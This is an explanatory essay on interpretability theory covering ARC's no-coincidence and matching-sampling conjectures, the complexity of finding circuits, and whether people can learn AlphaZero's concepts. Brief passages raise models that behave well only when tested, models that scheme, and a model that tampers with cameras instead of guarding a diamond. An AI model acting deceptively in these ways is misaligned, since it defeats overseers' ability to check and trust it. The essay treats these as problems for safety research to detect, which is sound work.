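The advice should describe structure, such as "every bit is flipped", and the 99% condition stops V from accepting everything. V can still accept some circuits that lack the property, so the advice is strong evidence but not proof. Suppose a 30-bit circuit leaves the first ten bits alone and shuffles the other 20 without any pattern. Only 1,024 settings of those 20 bits end in ten zeros, and on average one of them gives a hit. About 37% of such circuits have no hits and therefore have the property, so V must accept them. But the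 only structure the advice can describe is the untouched bits, which all these circuits share. V will therefore probably also accept some circuits that do have a hit.

ARC first tried a simpler coincidence, a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. But V could detect that without advice by running a few random inputs, and many kinds of random circuit give a constant output anyway. Sampling doesn't help V detect property P, because when n is 100, a typical circuit gives a hit on only one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the relevant inputs. Finding no hits in a billion tries is therefore almost no evidence that a circuit has P.

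### What a proof or refutation would take

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, as a filled-in grid proves that a sudoku has a solution. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a proof. Whether a circuit has property P is a coNP question, since a single hit proves that it lacks P. Proving that it has P might require trying all 2²ⁿ inputs. If V could never accept a circuit that lacks P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. ARC's version is weaker because V may wrongly accept some circuits, as long as it rarely does so for random ones.

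This equivalence requires property P to be as hard to decide as any coNP question. ARC's argument for that is sound, except that a footnote has "satisfiable" where it should have "unsatisfiable". Given any formula F that turns n bits into 0 or 1, ARC builds a reversible circuit whose input is three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The circuit always leaves x and y unchanged. It leaves z unchanged if F(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if F(x) = 0. If F is satisfiable, meaning that some x makes F(x) = 1, then that x followed by any y and n zeros comes out unchanged, which is a hit. If F is unsatisfiable, the final zeros always become ones, so there are no hits. The circuit therefore has property P exactly when F is unsatisfiable. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is a standard hard problem in coNP, so ARC's conclusion stands.

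By early December 2026 nobody had proved or refuted the conjecture. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. If P = NP, then V could work out on its own whether a circuit has the property, and the conjecture would be true. Refuting the conjecture would therefore also prove that P differs from NP, which is a major open problem. ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by sheer luck. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that a plausible extra assumption would strengthen the conjecture, but it doesn't settle whether the conjecture is true.

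### From circuits to networks

ARC bases its belief that networks are explainable on the broader principle, and says that a refutation might make it change direction. But results about circuits do not automatically apply to networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) tried to narrow this gap by finding random networks that behave like random functions, as random reversible circuits do.

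In many networks, correlations between inputs don't fade to zero with depth. The common neuron function max(0, z) never gives a negative number, so every input pushes the activations the same way. For two inputs with a correlation of 0, Dunbar and Aaronson's formula gives about 0.32 after one layer of these neurons and 0.49 after two, and the correlation approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, they showed that correlations fade to zero only if the neuron function is non-linear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The S-shaped function tanh meets this condition, and so does max(0, z) with about 0.4 subtracted from its output.

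Dunbar and Aaronson then restated the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, each +1 or −1, and n outputs. The coincidence is that no input makes all the outputs negative. As stated, this is not rare enough. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we should expect one such input on average. If the outputs are independent, about 37% of random networks will have no such input, and V can't accept all of those networks while rejecting 99% of random networks. Asking about only half the outputs would fix this, since we would then expect 2^(n/2) such inputs on average. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true. In their view, a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits are common and that we should expect them inside AI models.

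None of these versions requires people to be able to read the advice. ARC does not think it is safe to assume that people will understand the structures that matter for safety, and it expects its explanations of networks to be as long as the networks and perhaps as hard to read. It wants algorithms to use these explanations, for example to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic.

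### Matching random samples

The usual way to estimate how often something happens is to run the model many times and count. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which knowledge of a model's structure does far better. Suppose that a catastrophe occurs only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds one time in a million. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can multiply the probabilities:

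10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Measuring the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, whereas seeing the catastrophe once would take about 10¹⁸. This saving depends entirely on knowing that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

ARC's matching sampling principle is that the right explanation always makes it possible to do at least as well as sampling. More exactly, for every network design there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation π at most a constant number of times as long as the weights. For any tolerance ε, G must take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and its estimate of the network's average output must satisfy

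(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output.

With ε = 0.01, G has the time of about 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as an average over 10,000 random inputs.

G must also be "mechanistic". Otherwise it could just take samples, and the principle would be trivial. ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but roughly, the estimate must not depend on the assumption that the network behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones. Suppose a network has 2²⁰ possible inputs, a rough analysis of its structure gives an average output of 0, and the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator changes its estimate only for the 100 tested inputs and keeps 0 for the rest, which gives an average of 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until it receives an explanation of why the output is 1. This seems unreasonable for an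 ordinary network, but it makes sense for one that may behave well only when someone is testing it.

Someone could also cheat by writing an explanation that only states the average. ARC's full version therefore gives the network a second input, the context, and requires G to be accurate on average over random contexts. A short explanation can't list the average for every context.

The principle does not require a reason for everything. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 half the time, according to a rough analysis, but actually does so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and 502 of their 1,024 settings give 1, which is ten fewer than half and could easily happen by chance. A good explanation identifies the ten bits, and G then tries all 1,024 settings. ARC treats the gap of one percentage point as randomness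 that has no explanation.

Even if an explanation exists, it is no use if nobody can find it. Cryptographers have strong reasons to believe that someone could disguise a program so well that nobody could efficiently recover its structure from the finished code. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version of the principle, in which a second algorithm tracks training and builds the explanation as the structure forms. Every training algorithm should have an explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If the two took equally long, explaining would double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

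Watching training can also reveal facts about a network that nobody could briefly demonstrate afterwards. If a training algorithm tried millions of random networks and kept the one with the highest average output, the explaining algorithm could record that the network was selected for its high average, but G would have to use this record without verifying it.

### Random networks and trained ones

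In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues showed that a mechanistic method can beat sampling at estimating the average output of networks with random weights (*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). These networks have layers of neurons but no attention, and their inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution.

The method tracks the statistics of all possible inputs from layer to layer, without running any input through the network. When a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, simple algebra gives the new means and correlations exactly. Each neuron then applies max(0, z) to its input z, which is harder to handle. If z is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the neuron's average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. But the output is no longer normally distributed, so this formula alone can't give the next layer's average.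 The method therefore tracks cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with means (order one) and covariances (order two). Those of order three and above measure how far a distribution is from normal. With n neurons per layer, tracking cumulants up to order K leaves a squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of a fixed depth and small enough ε, the method reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers neurons whose functions are polynomials. In experiments with max(0, z) and 256 neurons per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to order four, although wider networks should reverse this.

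The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events, which matter most for safety. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero if an event is much rarer than one in 5,695. The method's typical error was still less than 30% of the true probability for events about 100 times rarer than one in 5,695.

These networks are very different from language models. Their random weights contain no learned structure, so the method needs no explanation π, and its guarantees don't extend to trained networks. When Wu and colleagues used it to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They also measured computation by counting arithmetic operations, and their current program spends most of its time on steps that add little to that count. Nobody yet knows how to match sampling on very deep random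 networks, let alone trained ones. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks.

A language model's inputs are a further problem because nobody has a formula for what people will type. ARC is willing to learn about inputs from samples, on the grounds that nothing has optimised nature to fool people, whereas training may have optimised a model's weights to do so. The harder task is to find structure in a trained network and turn it into useful advice. In 2026 one ARC researcher, giving a personal view, wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

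### Facts a network has simply learned

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of its plan. He doubts even the mathematical principle. The Hadamard conjecture, about square tables of +1s and −1s, is simple to state, and mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it.

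Matolcsi's main objection concerns what he calls empirical regularities. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in its training data. The reasons Obama became famous lie in American history, not in the network, so an explanation of GPT-2 should treat the pairing as a brute fact. But it can't treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, because a deceptive model could also behave well when asked to. ARC needs a way to tell these cases apart, and Matolcsi doesn't know of one.

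A rule that rewards deeper explanations could instead lead the explaining algorithm to derive connections that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model has stored the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but nothing that connects them. The algorithm might use all its compute deriving Newton's theory of gravity, which plays no part in the model's behaviour, and never reach the parts that matter for safety.

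A defender of ARC's plan replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. By reducing the error, training determines which facts a language model memorises and which it derives from a general rule, without anyone specifying this in advance. An explaining algorithm that ran alongside training might therefore inherit the same choices. Matolcsi answered that training only has to improve predictions, while explanations must also reveal scheming, even when revealing it doesn't improve predictions.

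Matolcsi also points out that a model's success may depend on things outside it, such as a Python interpreter or the contents of the internet. An explanation can't include all of them. It could instead appeal to the model's goals, much as people expect food in a shop because they trust the staff to stock the shelves. But the explanation "the model is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond in the vault" fits both a model that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras.

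He puts the chance that ARC's full plan will work at about zero, and says his colleagues usually gave it 10% to 20%. He wrote before most of the work on matching sampling, so his criticisms don't account for the results for random networks. But those results don't answer his criticisms, because random networks have learned no facts about the world. One ARC researcher eventually agreed that no realistic use of the plan can avoid the problem of empirical regularities, but still thought the problem would become easier once there was a precise notion of explanation.

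### The cost of finding a circuit

Most interpretability researchers have a more modest goal than ARC's. They want to find the circuit (the part of a network) that performs one task. Even this can take a very large amount of computation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how much is needed for networks made of layers of neurons, which are also a component of transformers.

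One problem is to find, for a given network, input and number u, a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output by itself. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, because it takes one run. Finding one is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The problem stays hard for networks with few layers. Many such problems also stay hard if we accept a circuit that is only close to the smallest, or an algorithm that is sometimes wrong.

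If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, even checking a candidate can be hard, because the two might differ on any input that hasn't been tested. Some problems of this kind are harder than any problem in NP, if widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true. According to Adolfi and colleagues, this helps explain why circuits that work on researchers' test inputs often fail on others.

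Other questions are manageable. To find neurons that respond mostly to a given concept, researchers can run examples with and without the concept and compare each neuron's activations. Adolfi and colleagues also found a fast way to get a weaker kind of circuit, which they call quasi-minimal. Such a circuit works by itself and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it.

To find such a circuit, researchers can put the neurons in any order and consider removing them one by one. The complete network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more neuron must break it. To locate such a point, they remove the first half of the neurons and test what is left. If it works, they remove half of the rest, and if it doesn't, they put half of the removed neurons back. Each test halves the range in which the point can lie, so a million neurons take about 20 tests. The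 circuit may still contain many neurons that it doesn't need.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using a network with two inputs, a and b, and six parts. Part 1 copies b, parts 2 and 3 copy a, parts 4 and 5 compute the exclusive-or of a and b, and part 6 is always 0. The network outputs the exclusive-or of all six parts, which is always b because the duplicates cancel out.

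| Kind of circuit | What breaks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Smallest possible | Removing anything, and no working circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

Someone who started with the whole network and removed parts one at a time would remove part 6 and then stop, because removing any one of parts 1 to 5 would break the circuit. Those five parts are therefore also a locally minimal circuit. They might lead that person to conclude that the network needs a, although part 1 alone is enough. For a network with N parts, Hadad and colleagues' method for reaching a locally minimal circuit can take about N² tests, which is a trillion tests for a million parts.

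Each test can also be slow. Hadad and colleagues use software to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's over a continuous range of inputs, such as all images that differ slightly from a given one. Their circuits for vision models had this guarantee, whereas tiny changes to an image could make circuits that standard methods had found by sampling stop matching the network. They did not test language models.

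### Worst cases and trained networks

If P = NP, every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, including the problem of finding a small circuit for one input. The claim that these searches are infeasible therefore assumes that P differs from NP, which almost all experts believe but nobody had proved by early December 2026.

Even with that assumption, NP-hardness only rules out a method that is fast on every network. To prove it, theorists typically show how to encode a known hard problem as a network, and training may never produce a network like that. Deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable is also NP-hard, but software routinely does it for industrial formulas with huge numbers of variables. The same caution applies to *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), which proves that finding the fewest neurons needed for a given job is NP-hard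 even with one input and one output. This result is a reason to use approximate methods, but it doesn't establish how well they work on real models.

Adolfi and colleagues defend their focus on the worst case by arguing that nobody knows enough about trained networks to say what makes them special. They also point to experiments in which current search methods disagree with one another or return circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour. These results are weak evidence that real networks are hard cases, since a search method can fail on an easy problem if it is badly designed or if the network has no small circuit to find.

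These hardness results also concern someone who receives only a finished network. ARC's explaining algorithm would have access to every step of training. Nobody has shown that this extra information is enough to find a full explanation of a trained language model, and the hardness results don't rule it out.

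## Could a model use concepts that no person can learn?

Even if an algorithm found the full explanation of a network, people might lack the concepts to follow it. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in their second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern that no Go player had thought of, and say that people have yet to understand it. A correct account of the move would have to mention this pattern, and readers without the concept wouldn't understand the account.

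Ayonrinde and Jaburi picture the problem as two overlapping circles. One circle, M, contains the concepts that a machine uses, and the other, H, contains the concepts that people have. People can immediately understand whatever lies in the overlap. The rest of the machine's circle, M − H, contains concepts that people don't have yet but may be able to acquire. A student who has never heard of entropy, for example, can learn about it in a physics course. An alien concept is one that matters to the model's computation and that people couldn't learn even with good teaching. If A is the set of alien concepts, then

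A ⊂ M − H.

A few concepts that no person can learn would do little harm to interpretability if they played only a minor part in the model's behaviour. Many such concepts would be a serious problem, and so would a few that the model depended on for something important.

### A conjecture with an undefined term

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that this problem won't arise. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that has implicit explanatory knowledge and belongs to some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that people can understand most of the important behaviour. Both assume that people have plenty of time, concise explanations, and tools to help them remember and think.

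Ayonrinde and Jaburi state that they offer no arguments for the truth of the principle. They also leave "explanatory complexity class" for others to define, and the strong form has very little content without a definition. The principle is true by definition if the class contains only intelligences that people can understand, but it is a very broad claim that covers minds nobody has encountered if the class contains every possible intelligence.

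The weak form has a similar problem with the word "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring understanding by how much of the variation in a model's behaviour people can explain. But Vaintrob's crude program, which looks only at the last few words, scores close to 100% on a similar measure. So people could understand "most" of a language model by this measure without understanding anything that makes it impressive.

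### Reasons to expect that people can learn them

The principle resembles a claim by the physicist David Deutsch. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares people to the universal computer, which Alan Turing described in the 1930s. This simple machine can imitate any other computing machine if it has the right program and enough time and memory. Deutsch argues that a more advanced mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and that we can add to both with computers and notebooks.

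Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain the analogy by saying, incorrectly, that any Turing machine can simulate any other. Only universal ones can, and many simple machines are not universal. Deutsch therefore needs to establish that people are universal in the corresponding sense.

Turing's result guarantees that a person with a pencil and unlimited paper and time could carry out every step of any network. But that person wouldn't necessarily understand the network, just as someone who worked through all the multiplications behind "Austin" still couldn't predict the answer for Oakland. Deutsch can point out that people have learned ideas their ancestors never needed, such as quantum mechanics. This is evidence of flexibility, but the record would look the same if there were also concepts that people can't learn, because it includes only the ones they have learned.

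Another argument for optimism is that people can learn anything part by part. Suppose someone shows a car engine to a 17th-century scholar. The scholar first has to learn that a spark can jump between two nearby pieces of metal, and that petrol burns and expands. After that, a frame-by-frame description of every moving part would eventually convince the scholar that the engine can run. The only remaining difficulty would be holding the whole description in mind. With neural networks, people already know the building blocks, such as addition and multiplication.

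But a scholar who has checked every frame may still not know what will happen if a valve sticks. To work that out, the scholar needs ideas such as compression and timing, each of which summarises thousands of frames. Such ideas work for an engine because engineers gave its parts separate jobs. Training doesn't have to organise a network that way. So the argument shows that people can follow any single step in a network, but not that the steps can be grouped into ideas people can use.

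### Do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

People would have fewer new concepts to learn if machines tended to develop the same concepts as people. AlphaZero, a later program from the developers of AlphaGo, learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations. Nothing in its training rewarded playing or thinking like a person, so it probably developed these concepts because they are useful in chess.

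In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim, that networks trained on different data for different tasks are converging on a shared model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. As part of their evidence, they tested whether image models and language models treat the same things as similar. More capable models agreed more, but the best agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Similarly, in 2014 the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual systems.

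Even if a network resembles the brain, people may not be able to learn its concepts. People recognise faces easily but can't describe the calculations their visual system uses. A network could use the same calculations and be just as hard to explain.

There is also evidence that networks move away from human concepts as they approach a decision. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They call the deeper representations alien, but their result shows only that familiar concepts are harder to detect there. The deeper layers might contain other concepts that people could learn, or they might have combined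 the familiar ones into a choice of move.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen. They argue that the gap seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but that machines that surpass people will know things people don't. They also point out that a meaningless change to one word in a prompt can completely change a model's answer, and that nobody can yet explain why. This is a good argument against relying on human and machine concepts to converge, but it doesn't settle whether people could learn the new concepts if someone taught them.

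### Reasons to doubt it

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known argument that there are ideas people can never grasp. In 1989 he called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that property. Monkeys can understand things that rats can't, and people can understand things that monkeys can't. McGinn saw no reason to think people could understand everything, and suggested that we are closed to whatever explains how brains produce consciousness.

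The comparison with monkeys makes closure believable, but people have language, writing and mathematics, which let them build new concepts out of old ones. Deutsch would say that this ability makes people different in kind from monkeys. Nobody has settled the question, partly because it is hard to show that people can't learn a concept. One successful lesson proves that they can, but even a thousand failed lessons might be due to bad teaching rather than an alien concept.

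Neural networks also differ from McGinn's example because people can already inspect and change every number in a network. Any closure would therefore have to concern how those numbers work together.

Limits of memory and time are a more practical worry. Psychologists estimate that people can hold only about four unfamiliar items in mind at once. Experts get around this by treating a familiar pattern as a single item, as chess players do with common arrangements of pieces. Notes and computers help too, but a person still has to know which notes to look at. If a concept depended on fifty conditions that all affected one another, someone might apply it with a computer's help without ever understanding the reasons for the results.

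Even if each concept is easy to learn, a model may use too many for people to learn in the time they have. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many stand for familiar concepts, like "Texas", but suppose, using invented figures, that 1% stand for concepts people would have to learn, and that each takes an hour. Learning them all would take 300,000 hours, or 150 years of full-time study. A thousand people could share the work and finish in about two months, but each would know only 300 of the concepts, and nobody would know how they all work together. Every concept in this example is learnable in principle, as the strong form of Explanatory Optimism requires, but that would be little help to a developer who has to decide this month whether to release the model.

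In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that AI programs built around human knowledge of chess, Go, speech and vision repeatedly lost to programs that relied on general methods and more computation. He concluded that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

Sutton's history is strong evidence about how to build capable systems, but weaker evidence about whether people can understand them. AlphaZero, a good example of his lesson, learned without human knowledge, yet it contains many concepts that chess players recognise. A mind's contents can also be too complex for anyone to learn in full even if each part is learnable. If Sutton is right, people should expect to understand some of what a model has learned, but should not expect a short theory that covers all of it.

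### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether people can learn a machine's concepts. Chess suited the test because AlphaZero plays it better than any person, and because people have studied it for centuries, so what they already know is fairly clear.

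The team looked for concepts that lead AlphaZero to follow a plan. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible sequences of moves, chooses one and rejects others. Let z⁺ₜ be its activations after t moves of the chosen sequence, and z⁻ₜ its activations after t moves of a rejected one. The team searched for a list of numbers v that makes

‖v‖₁ as small as possible, with v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

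The inequality means the concept v is at least as strongly present throughout the chosen sequence as in the rejected one. If AlphaZero's plan was to avoid something, the team reversed the inequality. Keeping ‖v‖₁ small makes most of the numbers in v zero, which removes irrelevant information. If every number in v were zero, the inequality as written would still hold, so the search also needs a rule that excludes this case. To make accidental matches less likely, the team compared each chosen sequence with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves.

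It concentrated on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas AlphaZero learned late in training. It also chose layers in which AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In one of these layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for human games.

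This produced many candidates, which the team filtered twice. The teachability filter used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. For each concept, the team found positions that illustrated it and chose the latest version that agreed with the finished AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of them. The team then trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. In the examples the team reports, students learned much more from a concept's own positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link that figure to their rule for choosing the student, so it isn't the share of concepts that students were taught and failed to learn.

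The novelty filter tested whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct v more accurately than the same number of patterns from human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 17 would survive both filters. A concept counts as "novel" here if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, so a person may still have thought of it before.

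Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of chess, then studied three or four concepts each, and no two had the same set. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves, but without names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

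| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The published paper gives the last score as 7 of 15, but its stated gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16. The 44% in the earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also fits 7 of 16. Altogether, the players' correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52.

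In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, where it would help control the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This takes two moves instead of one, but the advanced pawn weakens the black king's defences. Several moves later, White can give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which are normally worth much less. White comes out ahead because the pawn has advanced, and would otherwise be lost after this trade.

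The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. But Schut and colleagues say it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept. They describe the concept roughly as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, and warn that this may be incomplete. So a person can apparently learn to use a machine's concept before anyone can put it into words.

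### What the grandmasters' scores can support

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. However, if each concept counts as one observation, eight gains and two losses totalling 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain is therefore less certain than the paper suggests.

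The study also had no control group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The new puzzles may have been easier, although the team assigned puzzles to the two tests at random. The players may also have learned only a general habit of looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think players at this level already do this, but they can't rule this explanation out.

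The earlier version of the study describes a concept that one grandmaster didn't learn. The team suggests that overthinking may have lowered some scores. The players called some puzzles "very complicated" and, even after seeing the answer, said one idea was hard to spot. They had limited time and only four examples of each concept. Schut and colleagues think that longer study, or a chance to try other moves and see AlphaZero's replies, might have helped. The lack of improvement on five concepts therefore doesn't show that people can't learn them.

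The study's design is poorly suited to finding alien concepts, because the team wanted concepts it could teach and discarded most of the others before any person saw them. Its result supports the claim that M − H contains some things that people can learn, but gives almost no evidence about how much of M − H they can learn. The filter may also let through concepts that people can't learn, because it tests whether an earlier version of AlphaZero can learn them, and that version might be able to learn a concept that a person can't. To look for alien concepts, researchers would have to find concepts that help a network, try to teach them to people in several different ways, and see which ones nobody learns.

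Hewitt and colleagues call the concepts in the chess study "alien, but learnable". Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter definition of "alien" excludes any concept that someone has learned. The people who learned these concepts rank in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, so their success doesn't mean that an ordinary player could follow AlphaZero.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to avoid the problem of describing AlphaZero's concepts. Hewitt and colleagues want to name such concepts. They argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so an existing word such as "sentiment" can mislead researchers into thinking that a model's concept matches their own. A new word would remind them that they still have to find out what the concept covers.

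Hewitt and colleagues grant that people may already be able to describe anything with enough existing words, but argue that long descriptions are hard to build on. For example, people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would have trouble talking about houseboats. The researchers also acknowledge that having a name for a concept isn't the same as understanding it. Following the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, they expect people to learn concepts just beyond what they already know, which is why the chess study recruited champions.

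The method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word it reads as a list of numbers. Training adjusts only the new word's list, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

In two small experiments, Hewitt and colleagues used new words to teach human concepts to Gemma, a Google language model. One word made Gemma much more likely to write answers of a requested length, which it never did in their tests without the word. Another made its answers more varied. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. Ten random guesses would have about a 69% chance (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). The new word greatly improved Gemma's chances.

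Only their last experiment tried to convey a concept from the machine to people. They trained a word to mean "good by Gemma's own standards", using answers that Gemma had scored high or low. Gemma wrote a tiramisu recipe in rich, effusive language when asked for an extremely "good" one in this sense, and refused to give a recipe when asked for an extremely "not good" one. Gemma scored 50 answers of each kind, and the averages were 3.8 out of 5 for "good" and 3.2 for "not good". This small difference shows that the word captured something about those standards, though people still had to read the answers and guess what it was.

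In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers. They then asked Gemma what each word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with Gemma's description. On average, the words moved Gemma's behaviour 92% of the way from its usual answers to the training examples, and Gemma's descriptions moved it 83% of the way. But for a word that made Gemma use "like" very often, the description moved its behaviour only 32% of the way.

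Some of Gemma's explanations worked on machines but made little sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "in a single sentence". When the team asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

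These synonyms stand for brevity, a concept everyone has, and anyone can memorise that "lack" makes these models brief, so they are not evidence of alien concepts. But they show that a description can work on a model without informing a person. Models can also have trouble with words that people have recently invented. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) recounts an earlier finding that machine translation scores nearly halved, on average, when such a word replaced a near-synonym in a sentence.

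The follow-up also included a concept closer to a machine's own. It covered answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. A new word helped the team request such answers, but the reported tests measured how the model responded to the word, not whether people came to understand the concept.

People can also use the possibility of alien concepts to defend a bad method. Some saliency maps, for example, look the same for trained and untrained networks. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest that such maps might contain machine concepts that people and their measurements can't detect. Researchers could test this by giving the maps to another network and checking whether they help it predict the first network's behaviour. Unless they do, the simpler conclusion is that the maps contain little information about what the network learned.

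### Solutions that physicists can't follow

Researchers might extract physical laws from neural networks and still learn little if the networks' methods and solutions make no sense to people, according to *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (Newsroom America, 2026). The article summarises "AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?", an excerpt from Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution* that *MIT Technology Review* published in late November 2026.

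Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, probably in the near future. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because physicists want to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks tools, perhaps including AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. So he predicts that physicists will fall behind, but doesn't claim that they could never catch up. His remedy, like the scholar's lesson about the engine, works only if the pieces add up to something a person can use.

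Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on both the chess study and the new words, now aims to teach people at least some of what networks have learned. As Newsroom America reports, chess may be an unusually easy case, because science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Scientists also expect to explain their methods to one another, whereas a grandmaster in the study could get full marks for finding AlphaZero's move without being able to explain why it was right.

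## How much of today's language models can people read?

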